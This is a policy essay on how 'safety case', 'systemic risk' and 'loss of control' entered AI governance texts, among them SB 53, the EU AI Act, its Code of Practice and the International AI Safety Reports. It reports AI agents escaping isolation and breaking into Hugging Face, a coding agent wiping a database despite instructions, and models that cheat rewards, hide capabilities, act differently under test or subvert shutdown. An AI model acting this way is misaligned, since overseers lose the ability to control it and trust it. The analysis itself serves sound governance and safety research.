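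OpenAI also sets a much higher threshold for severe harm than California does. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion could count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but would fall far short of OpenAI's definition. This difference may be one reason the company wrote a second document for the regulators.

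### Risk management and the safety case

SaferAI's grading shows how strongly older industries influence the newer concept. Its criteria come from a framework that draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking. Banks, for example, have a board committee for risk, a chief risk officer, and internal auditors who check both. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also cites a general management standard for AI, ISO 42001. This borrowing fits Carstensen's image of the handyman who uses what is in the workshop. SaferAI found the best existing practice in corporate governance, which is easy to borrow, and the weakest in risk analysis. Airlines can learn from past crashes, but AI companies have no comparable record.

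The safety case is a more demanding concept borrowed from other industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began requiring operators to submit a safety case for each offshore installation after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to show that the installation is safe, and an inspector no longer has to prove that it is dangerous. Campaigners against landmines shifted the burden of proof in much the same way.

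*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed the same approach for companies that develop or deploy the most capable models. According to Stelling and colleagues, such a case usually rests on one of three arguments. If the danger is a cyberattack by an AI agent, the developer could argue that the agent lacks the skill to carry it out, that monitors and barriers would stop the attack, or that the agent is very unlikely to try. The first argument gets weaker as models improve. The third is hard to test, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

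Anthropic had already taken up part of the idea. Its 2025 policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, called for an "affirmative case" that identified the risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them. Its August 2026 risk report presents its argument on misalignment in eight numbered claims, including that severe and pervasive misalignment the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic has to rely mostly on judgement, without the failure rates from millions of flights that an aircraft engineer can often use to support an argument. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

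On 28 September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

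The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the initial guidelines, under which developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat, keep agents inside secure test environments, store records in a form that agents cannot alter, and set up monitors that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover training but not deployment, where most older industries use safety cases. That choice makes sense after an incident in which a model did damage before its release. By 18 November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

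The proposal brings back something close to the commitment to pause, because a developer without a convincing safety case would have to stop training. But the companies adopted safety cases without a regulator to judge them. Offshore operators in Britain can't operate until the regulator accepts their safety case. OpenAI's reviews are internal, and its Safety Advisory Group may examine them while a board committee oversees them.

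Outside review does not guarantee a sound safety case either. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared and checked it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI company that has already paid for most of a training run has a strong reason to make the same assumption, and SB 53 gives California no power to stop the run if the safety case is weak.

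## "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates many of the same models as California, but under another name. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts the heaviest duties for model developers on those with "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". During the final negotiations in 2023, RCG, a Spanish-speaking research group on global catastrophic risks, urged legislators in its *Position Paper* to create a distinct class of "frontier models", defined at first by computing power, and referred them to *Frontier AI Regulation* for a definition. The legislators created such a class and defined it by computing power, but they named it after "systemic risk", a term EU law already used for banks and online platforms.

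### From banks to platforms

Suppose Bank A owes €5 billion to Bank B, which has only €4 billion of capital to absorb losses. If A fails and repays nothing, B fails too, even if all its other loans are sound. Depositors who can't tell which bank is next withdraw their savings from several. Banks that need cash sell the same assets at the same time, which lowers the price and weakens everyone who still owns them. In September 2008 the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers caused losses at an American money market fund that held $785 million of its debt. Investors then withdrew from other funds too, until the US Treasury offered a guarantee.

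Economists call this danger systemic risk. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) quotes a standard definition from George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, in which systemic risk is the probability that a whole system breaks down, not just one of its parts, with losses that occur together. A 2010 EU regulation describes it as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The concept justifies rules that go beyond the safety of a single bank, because managers deciding how much risk to take count what their own bank could lose but not what its failure would cost everyone else. Regulators therefore designate some banks as "systemically important" and make them hold extra capital.

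The concept had begun to spread beyond finance by 2003, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development applied it to health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. Carey gives the example of aviation, which speeds up disaster relief but also the spread of a virus around the world.

The EU brought the term "systemic risk" into internet law with the Digital Services Act of 2022. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks from the design and use of their services, and take measures to reduce them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Outside auditors check the assessments and measures, and the Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the companies.

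Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, points out that the Digital Services Act never defines "systemic risk", so readers have to infer its meaning from these examples. A study published by the Commission in August 2023 suggested one way to measure it for disinformation. The more dangerous content is in its context, the smaller the audience it needs to become systemic, according to a summary of the study in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written soon after legislators agreed on the AI Act. A platform can pose a systemic risk simply because so many people use it, even if its failure would not bring down other platforms the way a bank's failure can bring down other banks.

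### The problem of general-purpose models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law on product safety. The proposal classified AI systems by risk, based mainly on their intended purpose. Software that ranks job applicants was high-risk, for example, while a spam filter built with the same techniques was not. The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to count as high-risk.

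General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, because one model can write poems, rank job applicants and answer questions about viruses. If the model's developer names no high-risk purpose, most of the duties fall on a company that uses it to build a hiring tool, even though that company did not choose the training data and usually cannot inspect the model. Hopster would call this a conceptual gap, because the law had categories for uses but none for a model that could have almost any use.

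The Council, where member states' governments negotiate, changed its approach as its presidency rotated. Slovenia's presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. France's added a title about it in 2022. Under the Czech presidency, on 6 December 2022, the governments agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and to settle the details later. Developers could still avoid these requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms of service. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT six days earlier. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators.

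The European Parliament had moved more slowly, so it had time to react. Its June 2023 position used the researchers' term "foundation models" for large models that others can adapt to many tasks. It would have required developers to involve independent experts and to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The Parliament treated all foundation models alike, apart from extra transparency rules for those that generate content, and did not organise these duties around systemic risk.

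### How the term entered the Act

| Date | Text | Models with the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No separate class; duties depend on intended purpose |
| December 2022 | Council position | General-purpose systems that may serve high-risk purposes |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | All foundation models |
| October 2023 | Spanish presidency's plan | "Very capable" foundation models and general-purpose systems "at scale" |
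| Early November 2023 | Spanish presidency's draft | "High-impact" foundation models |
| 19 November 2023 | Commission compromise | Models with "systemic risks" |
| 8 December 2023 | Political agreement | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk |

Spain held the Council presidency during the final talks. Its plan had light transparency duties for all foundation models and further duties for "very capable" ones, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with three AI companies. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) objected that the concepts separating the tiers were not clearly defined, and asked negotiators to reject the tier for systems "at scale". By mid-November the presidency was calling its upper tier "high-impact" models,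 according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.

France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* dates the crisis to 10 November. According to *EU AI legislation commission seeks to reinstate framework focusing on AI*, the Commission circulated a compromise nine days later that kept the tiers and added codes of practice for models with systemic risks. The Commission therefore appears to have introduced the term "systemic risk" into the rules on AI models less than three weeks before the final deal.

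Published accounts of the talks do not name the official who chose the term or give a reason, but the term had advantages. The Commission already supervised systemic risks on platforms, and the largest platforms had submitted their first risk assessments by the end of August. The choice fits Swidler's tool kit theory. The codes of practice also gave the three governments part of what they wanted. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* suggests that time pressure, the vigorous debate about existential risk and the similarity to platform regulation probably all played a role.

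"Systemic" could also have referred to a model's demonstrated effects on society. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that studies foundation models, proposed reserving the stricter duties for models with such effects, measured by numbers of customers, users or applications. A new AI Office would set the exact threshold. This would have been closer to the Digital Services Act, but a little-used model that could help someone make a weapon would have stayed in the lower tier.

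IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation* reports that negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose AI after more than 22 hours of talks. The law professor Hacker (2023) welcomed the extra duties for models with systemic risk but thought rules on cybersecurity, content moderation and safety should apply to all foundation models.

The result resembles the work of Carstensen's handyman, since the drafters fitted parts from several sources into a product safety law. The two tiers follow the Digital Services Act, and a developer's right to contest its classification follows the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. Researchers on frontier AI had proposed using computing power as a threshold.

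### Did ChatGPT change how the EU discussed risk?

Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025), in *Post-GPT Policy*, studied how the discussion of risk in EU policy documents and media articles shifted around ChatGPT's rise and the introduction of the AI Act. They combined close reading with guided BERTopic, a program that groups passages with similar meanings into topics, guided by words researchers supply for topics they expect to find. They found an emphasis on cybersecurity, the unequal distribution of computing resources between regions, education about AI, and the implications of risks that occur at scale.

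The last of these fits the Act's new concept well. But ChatGPT and the legislation overlapped in time, so a comparison over time cannot easily separate their effects. A topic's prominence also does not show which officials read which texts.

According to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied parliamentary documents and found that the Parliament's stories about AI changed little between 2020 and 2024, even after ChatGPT was released. Throughout, the documents presented AI as something that coordinated regulation could govern. This continuity does not rule out new concerns, because legislators can add a danger to their list and still tell the same story about how governments deal with dangers.

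*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) compared eight EU texts from 2019 to 2025. It found that "risk" remained prominent throughout, while the emphasis moved from ethics to enforcement and attention to the environment and the future of work declined. The sample is small and mixes very different kinds of text, so part of that change may reflect the difference between an ethics guideline and a statute.

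### The definition, clause by clause

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk in a single long sentence. Each clause either narrows or widens the concept.

| Clause | Effect |
|---|---|
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" | Limits the concept to risks connected with the abilities of the most advanced models |
| "having a significant impact on the Union market due to their reach" | Covers models that affect the EU because they are widely used |
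| "or due to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | Adds harm that has not yet happened and does not require wide use |
| "on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole" | Lists what the law protects, ending with a category that could include almost anything |
| "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain" | Requires that the risk can spread through the companies and people who build on or use a model |

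The December 2023 deal, as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports it, joined reach and harm with "and", so a model apparently needed both to pose a systemic risk. The final text uses "or", so a model with few customers can pose one if its foreseeable effects are bad enough. This change brings the concept closer to the concerns of frontier AI researchers, who fear that one person with a dangerous model could do enormous damage.

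The opening clause is the most problematic. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which ranks models against one another without specifying what they can do. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also asks whether a risk is "specific" to advanced models if smaller ones share it. The report OpenAI published with GPT-4 listed dangers such as disinformation, bias and help with weapons, most of which researchers had already identified in smaller models. On a strict reading, a familiar harm could fall outside the definition even after it became widespread.

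The Act also in effect presumes that models with high-impact capabilities pose systemic risk. It puts them in the stricter class, labelled "with systemic risk", before anyone has established that they pose a particular risk. Their developers must then look for the systemic risks they may cause.

### The presumption at 10²⁵ operations

To avoid a dispute about every new model, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are simple calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, not to the computer's speed.

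Engineers often estimate the total by multiplying a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, by the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is almost four times the threshold. On the same day, Meta released a version with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The same formula gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for this version, so the presumption does not cover it, although Meta made both versions from much the same data.

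During the negotiations, officials considered thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ operations. The lowest would have covered models trained with hundreds of times less computing than OpenAI's GPT-3, which used roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. The highest, which *Frontier AI Regulation* had given as an example and California later adopted, would probably have exempted every model on the market in 2023. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, a tenth of California's.

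Developers must notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold, but may argue that its characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on features such as its autonomy, the size and quality of its training data and its number of business users. Carey reports that about 25 models had exceeded the threshold by 2025. That number will rise as developers use more computing power, while better data and methods let smaller models catch up with older, larger ones. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

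### What survived of the banking concept

The EU AI Act's concept of systemic risk keeps the ideas of spread and large scale from finance. A fault in one general-purpose model can appear in thousands of applications at once, much as a fall in the price of one asset can hurt every bank that holds it. The Act also keeps the regulatory technique of singling out a few important firms and giving them extra duties.

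The AI Act dropped contagion between institutions as a requirement for systemic risk. The developer of one model can cause a systemic risk under the Act even if every other developer's models work perfectly. For example, if terrorists used a model's advice to release a pathogen, the disease would spread from person to person, but no failure would spread from one AI company to another. Carey describes the change as a move from dangers that arise inside a network to ones that also arise between a technology and the society around it.

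Financial regulators also had past crises to study and decades of data on loans and losses, which they could use to estimate how many banks would fail if house prices fell by a fifth. Nobody has a comparable record for the harms that concern the AI Act's drafters, so the word "systemic" may imply that these harms are better understood than they are.

The Act used the borrowed term "systemic risk" to cover much of what concerned frontier researchers. Its recitals mention easier weapon development, offensive hacking, control problems, and models that copy themselves or train other models, but not human extinction. They also list threats to democracy and the spread of illegal or discriminatory content, which had long worried other groups. The term was broad enough to include each group's concerns, so the dispute over which mattered most continued in the next document.

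### The Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves the details to a Code of Practice. The AI Office, part of the Commission, organised the drafting from autumn 2024. Independent experts led the work, and roughly a thousand companies, academics, civil society groups and others could comment. Bengio, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, chaired the working group on technical measures against risk. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

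| Version | Risks that signatories must always assess | Treatment of other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Developers consider whether further risks apply |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | A separate list "for potential consideration", including risks to fundamental rights |
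| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Developers must search for further systemic risks in five areas, including fundamental rights and society as a whole |

Signatories must therefore assess loss of control, in which AI systems escape effective human direction, although the Act's definition of systemic risk does not mention it. The weapons and cyberattack categories closely match the risks that companies already tracked in their own frameworks. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* argues that AI safety debates influenced the treatment of systemic risk and the Code's separate chapter on safety and security. The Act had covered frontier AI risk under a term from banking, and the Code made that concern much easier to recognise.

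The Code may also have influenced company frameworks. Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025, two months after the final Code used the same phrase. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the company took the phrase from the Code.

Carey notes that the second and third drafts added several factors that can make a risk systemic, including how fast the harm escalates, whether it is reversible and whether it cascades from one system to another. Such cascades resemble the contagion that bank regulators worry about. In the final Code, cascading is only one contributing factor, so a risk can qualify as systemic without it.

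### The negotiators object

In March 2025, two weeks after the third draft of the Code appeared, eight of the people who negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas, who represented the Spanish presidency. The parliamentary signatories came from the centre-right, the liberals, the socialists and the Greens. They complained that the Code now made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, and said the legislators had never intended this.

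Their legal argument began with the definition of systemic risk, which lists fundamental rights and society as a whole alongside public health and security. On their reading, a model belongs to the stricter class because of its high capability or wide reach, and its developer must then assess every kind of systemic risk it may pose. They accused the drafters of confusing these two steps by using capability to decide which risks counted. They also cited European court rulings that a law's essential rules must be in the law itself, and argued that a code therefore could not narrow them.

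Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk* reports that supporters of the change justified it by saying that other laws already protected these rights. The article argues that this overestimates what those laws cover. EU data protection law, for example, gives people rights over their personal data, but it was not written to test whether a model can systematically influence voters.

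The drafters have a better argument in the Act's text. Systemic risks must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models, and much smaller programs have discriminated against job applicants for years, so discrimination is arguably not specific to advanced models. But neither side's reading gives full effect to the whole definition. If the "specific to" clause excludes every harm that a weaker model can also cause, the express mention of fundamental rights has little effect, and if it excludes none of them, the clause has almost no effect.

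In the final Code, the drafters kept the four compulsory risks, which signatories must assess whatever they think of them, but removed the suggestion that developers could ignore the rest. The negotiators won a requirement that signatories consider possible harm to fundamental rights and society when they look for further systemic risks, and assess any they identify. A signatory can still conclude that its model poses none of these further risks.

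Skinner's later work describes this kind of dispute, in which nobody can settle the meaning of a word from a neutral position. The letter's signatories had helped write the definition, but they no longer controlled how it would be interpreted. Judges generally give more weight to a statute's text, purpose and recitals than to what its drafters say afterwards.

### Permanent uncertainty or useful flexibility

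Carey argues that the legislators made uncertainty a permanent part of the law. Because scientists could not tell them which harms general-purpose models would cause, the legislators adopted the concept of systemic risk, which leaves the question open. Every threshold is based on existing models, so a revision only brings it up to date with what developers have recently built. He borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's description of such legal tests as empty formulas that give the impression of action. In places, Carey mistakenly treats the computing threshold as a speed rather than a total, but his argument does not depend on this.

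He compares the AI Act to EU fishing rules. Legislators relied on the scientific view that nets should let small fish escape so that stocks could recover. That view was already law when experts later questioned whether fleets should take the largest fish.

Carey also objects to the role of developers in filling the gap. They know most about their models, and they help to write the Code that tells them which risks to assess. He expects them to favour dangers that engineers can measure. A laboratory can test whether a model gives correct instructions for making a toxin, but it has no similar test for damage to democracy. The third draft demoted fundamental rights, which fits this prediction, but independent experts did the drafting and may have had reasons other than technical convenience.

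Carey also identifies a gap between the Act's rules for models and its rules for the products built on them. Suppose a small company uses a model with systemic risk to run a companionship app that millions of lonely people consult before an election. The model's developer has to assess systemic risks, but the app company may have to do little more than tell users they are talking to a machine, unless its product falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. Yet people encounter the model only through such products. Carey concedes that heavier duties for these companies could overwhelm small firms.

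The case for flexibility starts with the Commission's 2021 proposal, which listed high-risk uses in detail. Within twenty months, ChatGPT had become the most discussed AI product in the world, and it did not fit the list. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* presents the codes as a way to keep up with technical change and to involve people outside the companies. Courts have also applied broad terms such as "negligence" for centuries and made them more precise case by case. *Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation* names three things that affect how well a law lasts: the openness of its scope, its capacity to anticipate risks, and the institutions that enforce it.

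Part of Carey's criticism is weaker now that the final Code names four risks for developers to address. The uncertainty he describes also comes largely from the technology, and a narrower legal term would not have helped anyone predict what the next model could do. His point about delegation is harder to answer, because a flexible concept protects the public only if someone other than the developers can decide what it includes.

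In the EU that role belongs to the Commission, and ultimately to the courts. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that contests a fine could ask the EU's courts to rule on what "systemic risk" means.

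## "Loss of control"

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must always assess the risk of loss of control. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain cases of it, and a bill introduced in the United States Senate would have the Department of Energy test models for it. The worry is that AI systems may act in ways people do not want and cannot stop, perhaps because the systems pursue goals of their own. Specialists also discuss this as "misalignment", meaning a tendency to act against human intentions or values, and as "AI takeover", but neither term became a main category in the three texts.

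### Why officials chose "control"

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) traces the worry about losing control of machines to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which the mathematician Alan Turing cited when he raised the same possibility. Researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend have called their subject both "alignment" and "the control problem".

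Officials preferred the term "control" early on. A discussion paper that the British government published before the 2023 Bletchley summit had a section on loss of control, and the summit's declaration warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In that phrase, control is the problem and alignment helps to explain it. The EU's Code likewise names loss of control as the risk and lists misalignment as one of its possible sources, alongside deception and power-seeking.

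The phrase "loss of control" probably caught on partly because it was already familiar to engineers, regulators and armed forces. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, looked up the term in other industries. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path. In the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source, and in defence an enemy's seizure of a weapon. American cybersecurity guidance uses it for unauthorised access to personal data. Stix and colleagues concluded that these meanings vary too much to supply a definition for AI, so the phrase may have been accepted without an agreed meaning.

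The term also describes an outcome and leaves its cause open. "Misalignment" places the fault in a model and implies that its developer's training was to blame. "Takeover" suggests a machine that wants power, which many legislators regard as science fiction. People can lose control because of a software fault, their own reliance on automated decisions or a machine's resistance, so legislators who disagree about whether machines will resist can vote for the same clause. The 2023 extinction statement had gained signatures in a similar way, by leaving out who was to blame.

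The term "control" also suggests remedies familiar to institutions, such as supervision and an off switch. But it does not specify who should control the switch, and a developer, a user and a government may want different things from the same model.

These explanations are inferences from the texts, without testimony from the drafters. The dates also make it less clear that officials simply adopted researchers' name for the problem. Most of the 130 works that Stix and colleagues reviewed do not contain the phrase "loss of control". They think this is probably because it is a relatively new name for this category of threat. Official documents may have helped make it standard.

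### Three editions of one report

The governments at Bletchley commissioned an expert report on the science of AI safety, with Bengio as its chair. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) came out in May 2024, the full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) in January 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) in February 2026. All three have a section on loss of control, and each defines it differently.

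| Edition | Definition | Experts' views on likelihood | Risk from existing systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, 2024 | Society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm | Implausible, likely, or unlikely but worth attention because of its severity | None of significance, by broad agreement |
| 2025 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | Implausible, likely, or of modest likelihood but worth attention because of its severity | No meaningful risk of systems actively undermining control, though some show rudimentary versions of relevant abilities |
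| 2026 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible" | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention because of its severity | No immediate risk, but early signs of relevant abilities |

The 2025 edition defined loss of control by whether people could regain it, but left unclear whether a scenario counted if they could do so only with great difficulty. The 2026 definition includes such cases. Gruetzemacher bases an emergency planning scheme on the new definition. Under this scheme, governments need a response plan for cases where recovery would be extremely difficult. If recovery would be impossible, a response plan is useless, and governments have to strengthen infrastructure beforehand, for example by giving people physical means to shut down power systems quickly.

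Neither of the first two editions gives a probability, so the change in wording from "low" to "modest" likelihood does not record a measured increase. The interim report says that experts had no agreed method for estimating the probability. The 2026 edition at least identifies what they disagree about: how capable future systems will be, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

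The 2025 edition links loss of control more closely to extinction than the interim report does. The interim report notes that the signatories of the 2023 statement did not explicitly mention loss of control, but the 2025 edition lists it among the concerns behind the statement. Both editions say that the consequences of losing control need not be catastrophic, citing computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

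The 2025 edition distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising it. In the passive case, someone might approve a system's decisions without reading them because they trust it or because competitors do the same. Both the 2025 and 2026 editions concentrate on the active kind, and the 2025 edition says that researchers have studied the passive kind very little. The 2026 definition technically covers both, but officials who read only these sections would mostly learn about active loss of control.

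The 2026 edition adds the deployment environment to the conditions for loss of control. A customer service chatbot and an agent with access to cloud computing may contain the same model, but only the agent has an obvious opportunity to copy itself. Policymakers can regulate this environment even if scientists cannot predict a model's behaviour, by restricting which systems the model may use and what it may do without permission. The same edition, published five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, judged that existing agents could not yet operate independently for as long as loss of control would require.

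### Wording with legal consequences

The EU's Code sets a lower threshold for loss of control than any edition of the report. It covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). The threshold is lower mainly because of the word "reliably". Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The Code's wording could apply to this case because the user arguably could not reliably direct the agent. The 2025 report's definition could not apply, because regaining control was simple.

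SB 53 does not define loss of control. It lists loss of control of a frontier model among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that deleted all of a hospital's billing records would not meet this condition unless someone was hurt as a result.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced their bill on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes seven kinds of "loss-of-control scenario". An AI system fits if it:

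1. behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
2. deviates from its designers' or operators' rules;
3. changes operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
4. operates beyond its intended scope;
5. pursues goals other than the intended ones;
6. subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
7. otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity.

Only the seventh explicitly requires harm. Read literally, the first covers a chatbot that writes 120 words when asked for 100, because it has behaved contrary to its instructions. This breadth would cause limited harm, because the definition determines what the Department of Energy studies and forbids nothing by itself. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join the department's testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those who refused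 could not deploy their models and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not make deployment depend on a good test result.

Like SB 53, the bill treats deception separately from loss of control. Its category of "scheming behavior" covers systems that deceive their designers or operators, for instance by hiding their true capabilities. The senators kept more of the specialists' vocabulary than California did. Their bill would have the department assess whether AI systems could "pose existential threats to humanity" and draw up options for the government, including nationalisation. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, welcomed the bill as "an exciting step" towards preventing catastrophic and existential risks. The bill would reach the top of the ladder of uptake if Congress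 passed it, but on introduction it went only to a Senate committee.

### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues found that definitions disagree about how intelligent a system must be, whether people must lose control or only oversight, and whether they can recover. They fear that officials will "cry wolf" over minor faults and later miss the early signs of a disaster. They therefore propose three degrees:

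- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

To place real proposals on this scale, the paper draws scenarios from the 130 works. Forty scenarios matched at least one of four official or expert definitions, and twelve of those had enough detail to estimate economic damage. Four of the twelve ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The others involved war, a cyberattack, economic disruption and manipulation. The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks.

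The scheme lets officials classify an event as a small loss of control, which the 2026 report's definition does not. The accompanying graph makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. The graph plots severity against persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, but Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both, so it cannot distinguish a brief disaster from a lesser harm that nobody can stop. The least costly of the twelve scenarios had an estimated cost of $30 billion, so none of them was a Deviation, although that category probably covers nearly everything that has actually gone wrong with AI agents. Stix and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate and invite others to improve the method.

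Their practical advice, which does not depend on the graph, is to limit where people deploy a system, how it can affect the world and what it has permission to do.

### A place in accident analysis

Barrett and colleagues, writing for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, tried to fit loss of control into STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory that safety engineers already use. STAMP treats an organisation and its machines as a control structure. A controller sends commands to a process through actuators and uses sensors to monitor it. The controller is meant to keep the process within limits called safety constraints. In STAMP, safety problems arise when control fails and the system leaves those limits.

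Suppose a company tests an AI agent that must stay off the internet. The test team is the controller, the agent's activity is the process, the monitoring logs are the sensors, and the button that ends the test is an actuator. The team can lose control if the logs arrive too late, the button does not work, or the team wrongly believes the network is closed. Engineers use the associated method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), to search for such failures before an accident. They decide which losses to prevent, draw the control structure, identify commands that would be unsafe to give or omit, and work out what could cause those errors.

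In this theory, accidents in general are losses of control, and a runaway AI system is one example. The system does not need goals of its own for this to happen. The whole can become dangerous even when every part works as its designers intended, and older methods that look for broken components may miss this.

Barrett and colleagues say that their framework does not address alignment or whether anyone should train more capable systems. They assume the systems exist and consider how to control them. They work out only a simple structure with a single controller, leaving groups of agents and self-improving systems for later work, and they do not settle whether the method could apply to superintelligence. If regulators adopted this version of the concept, they would bring the worry into an established engineering discipline but leave out the part that led some researchers to call for a halt.

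Gruetzemacher also borrows from existing practice. His stages of response closely follow a US government guide to computer security incidents, and he compares automatic cut-offs for AI to the trading halts used when a stock market falls. He recommends such measures partly because they are politically easier to adopt than a pause in development.

### Names for the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were being tested with reduced safeguards and had first escaped from an environment meant to isolate them from the internet.

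On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced a "security incident during model evaluation". Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company now considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. If it was also an alignment failure, OpenAI has more to fix, because stronger containment during tests does not correct what a model learned in training.

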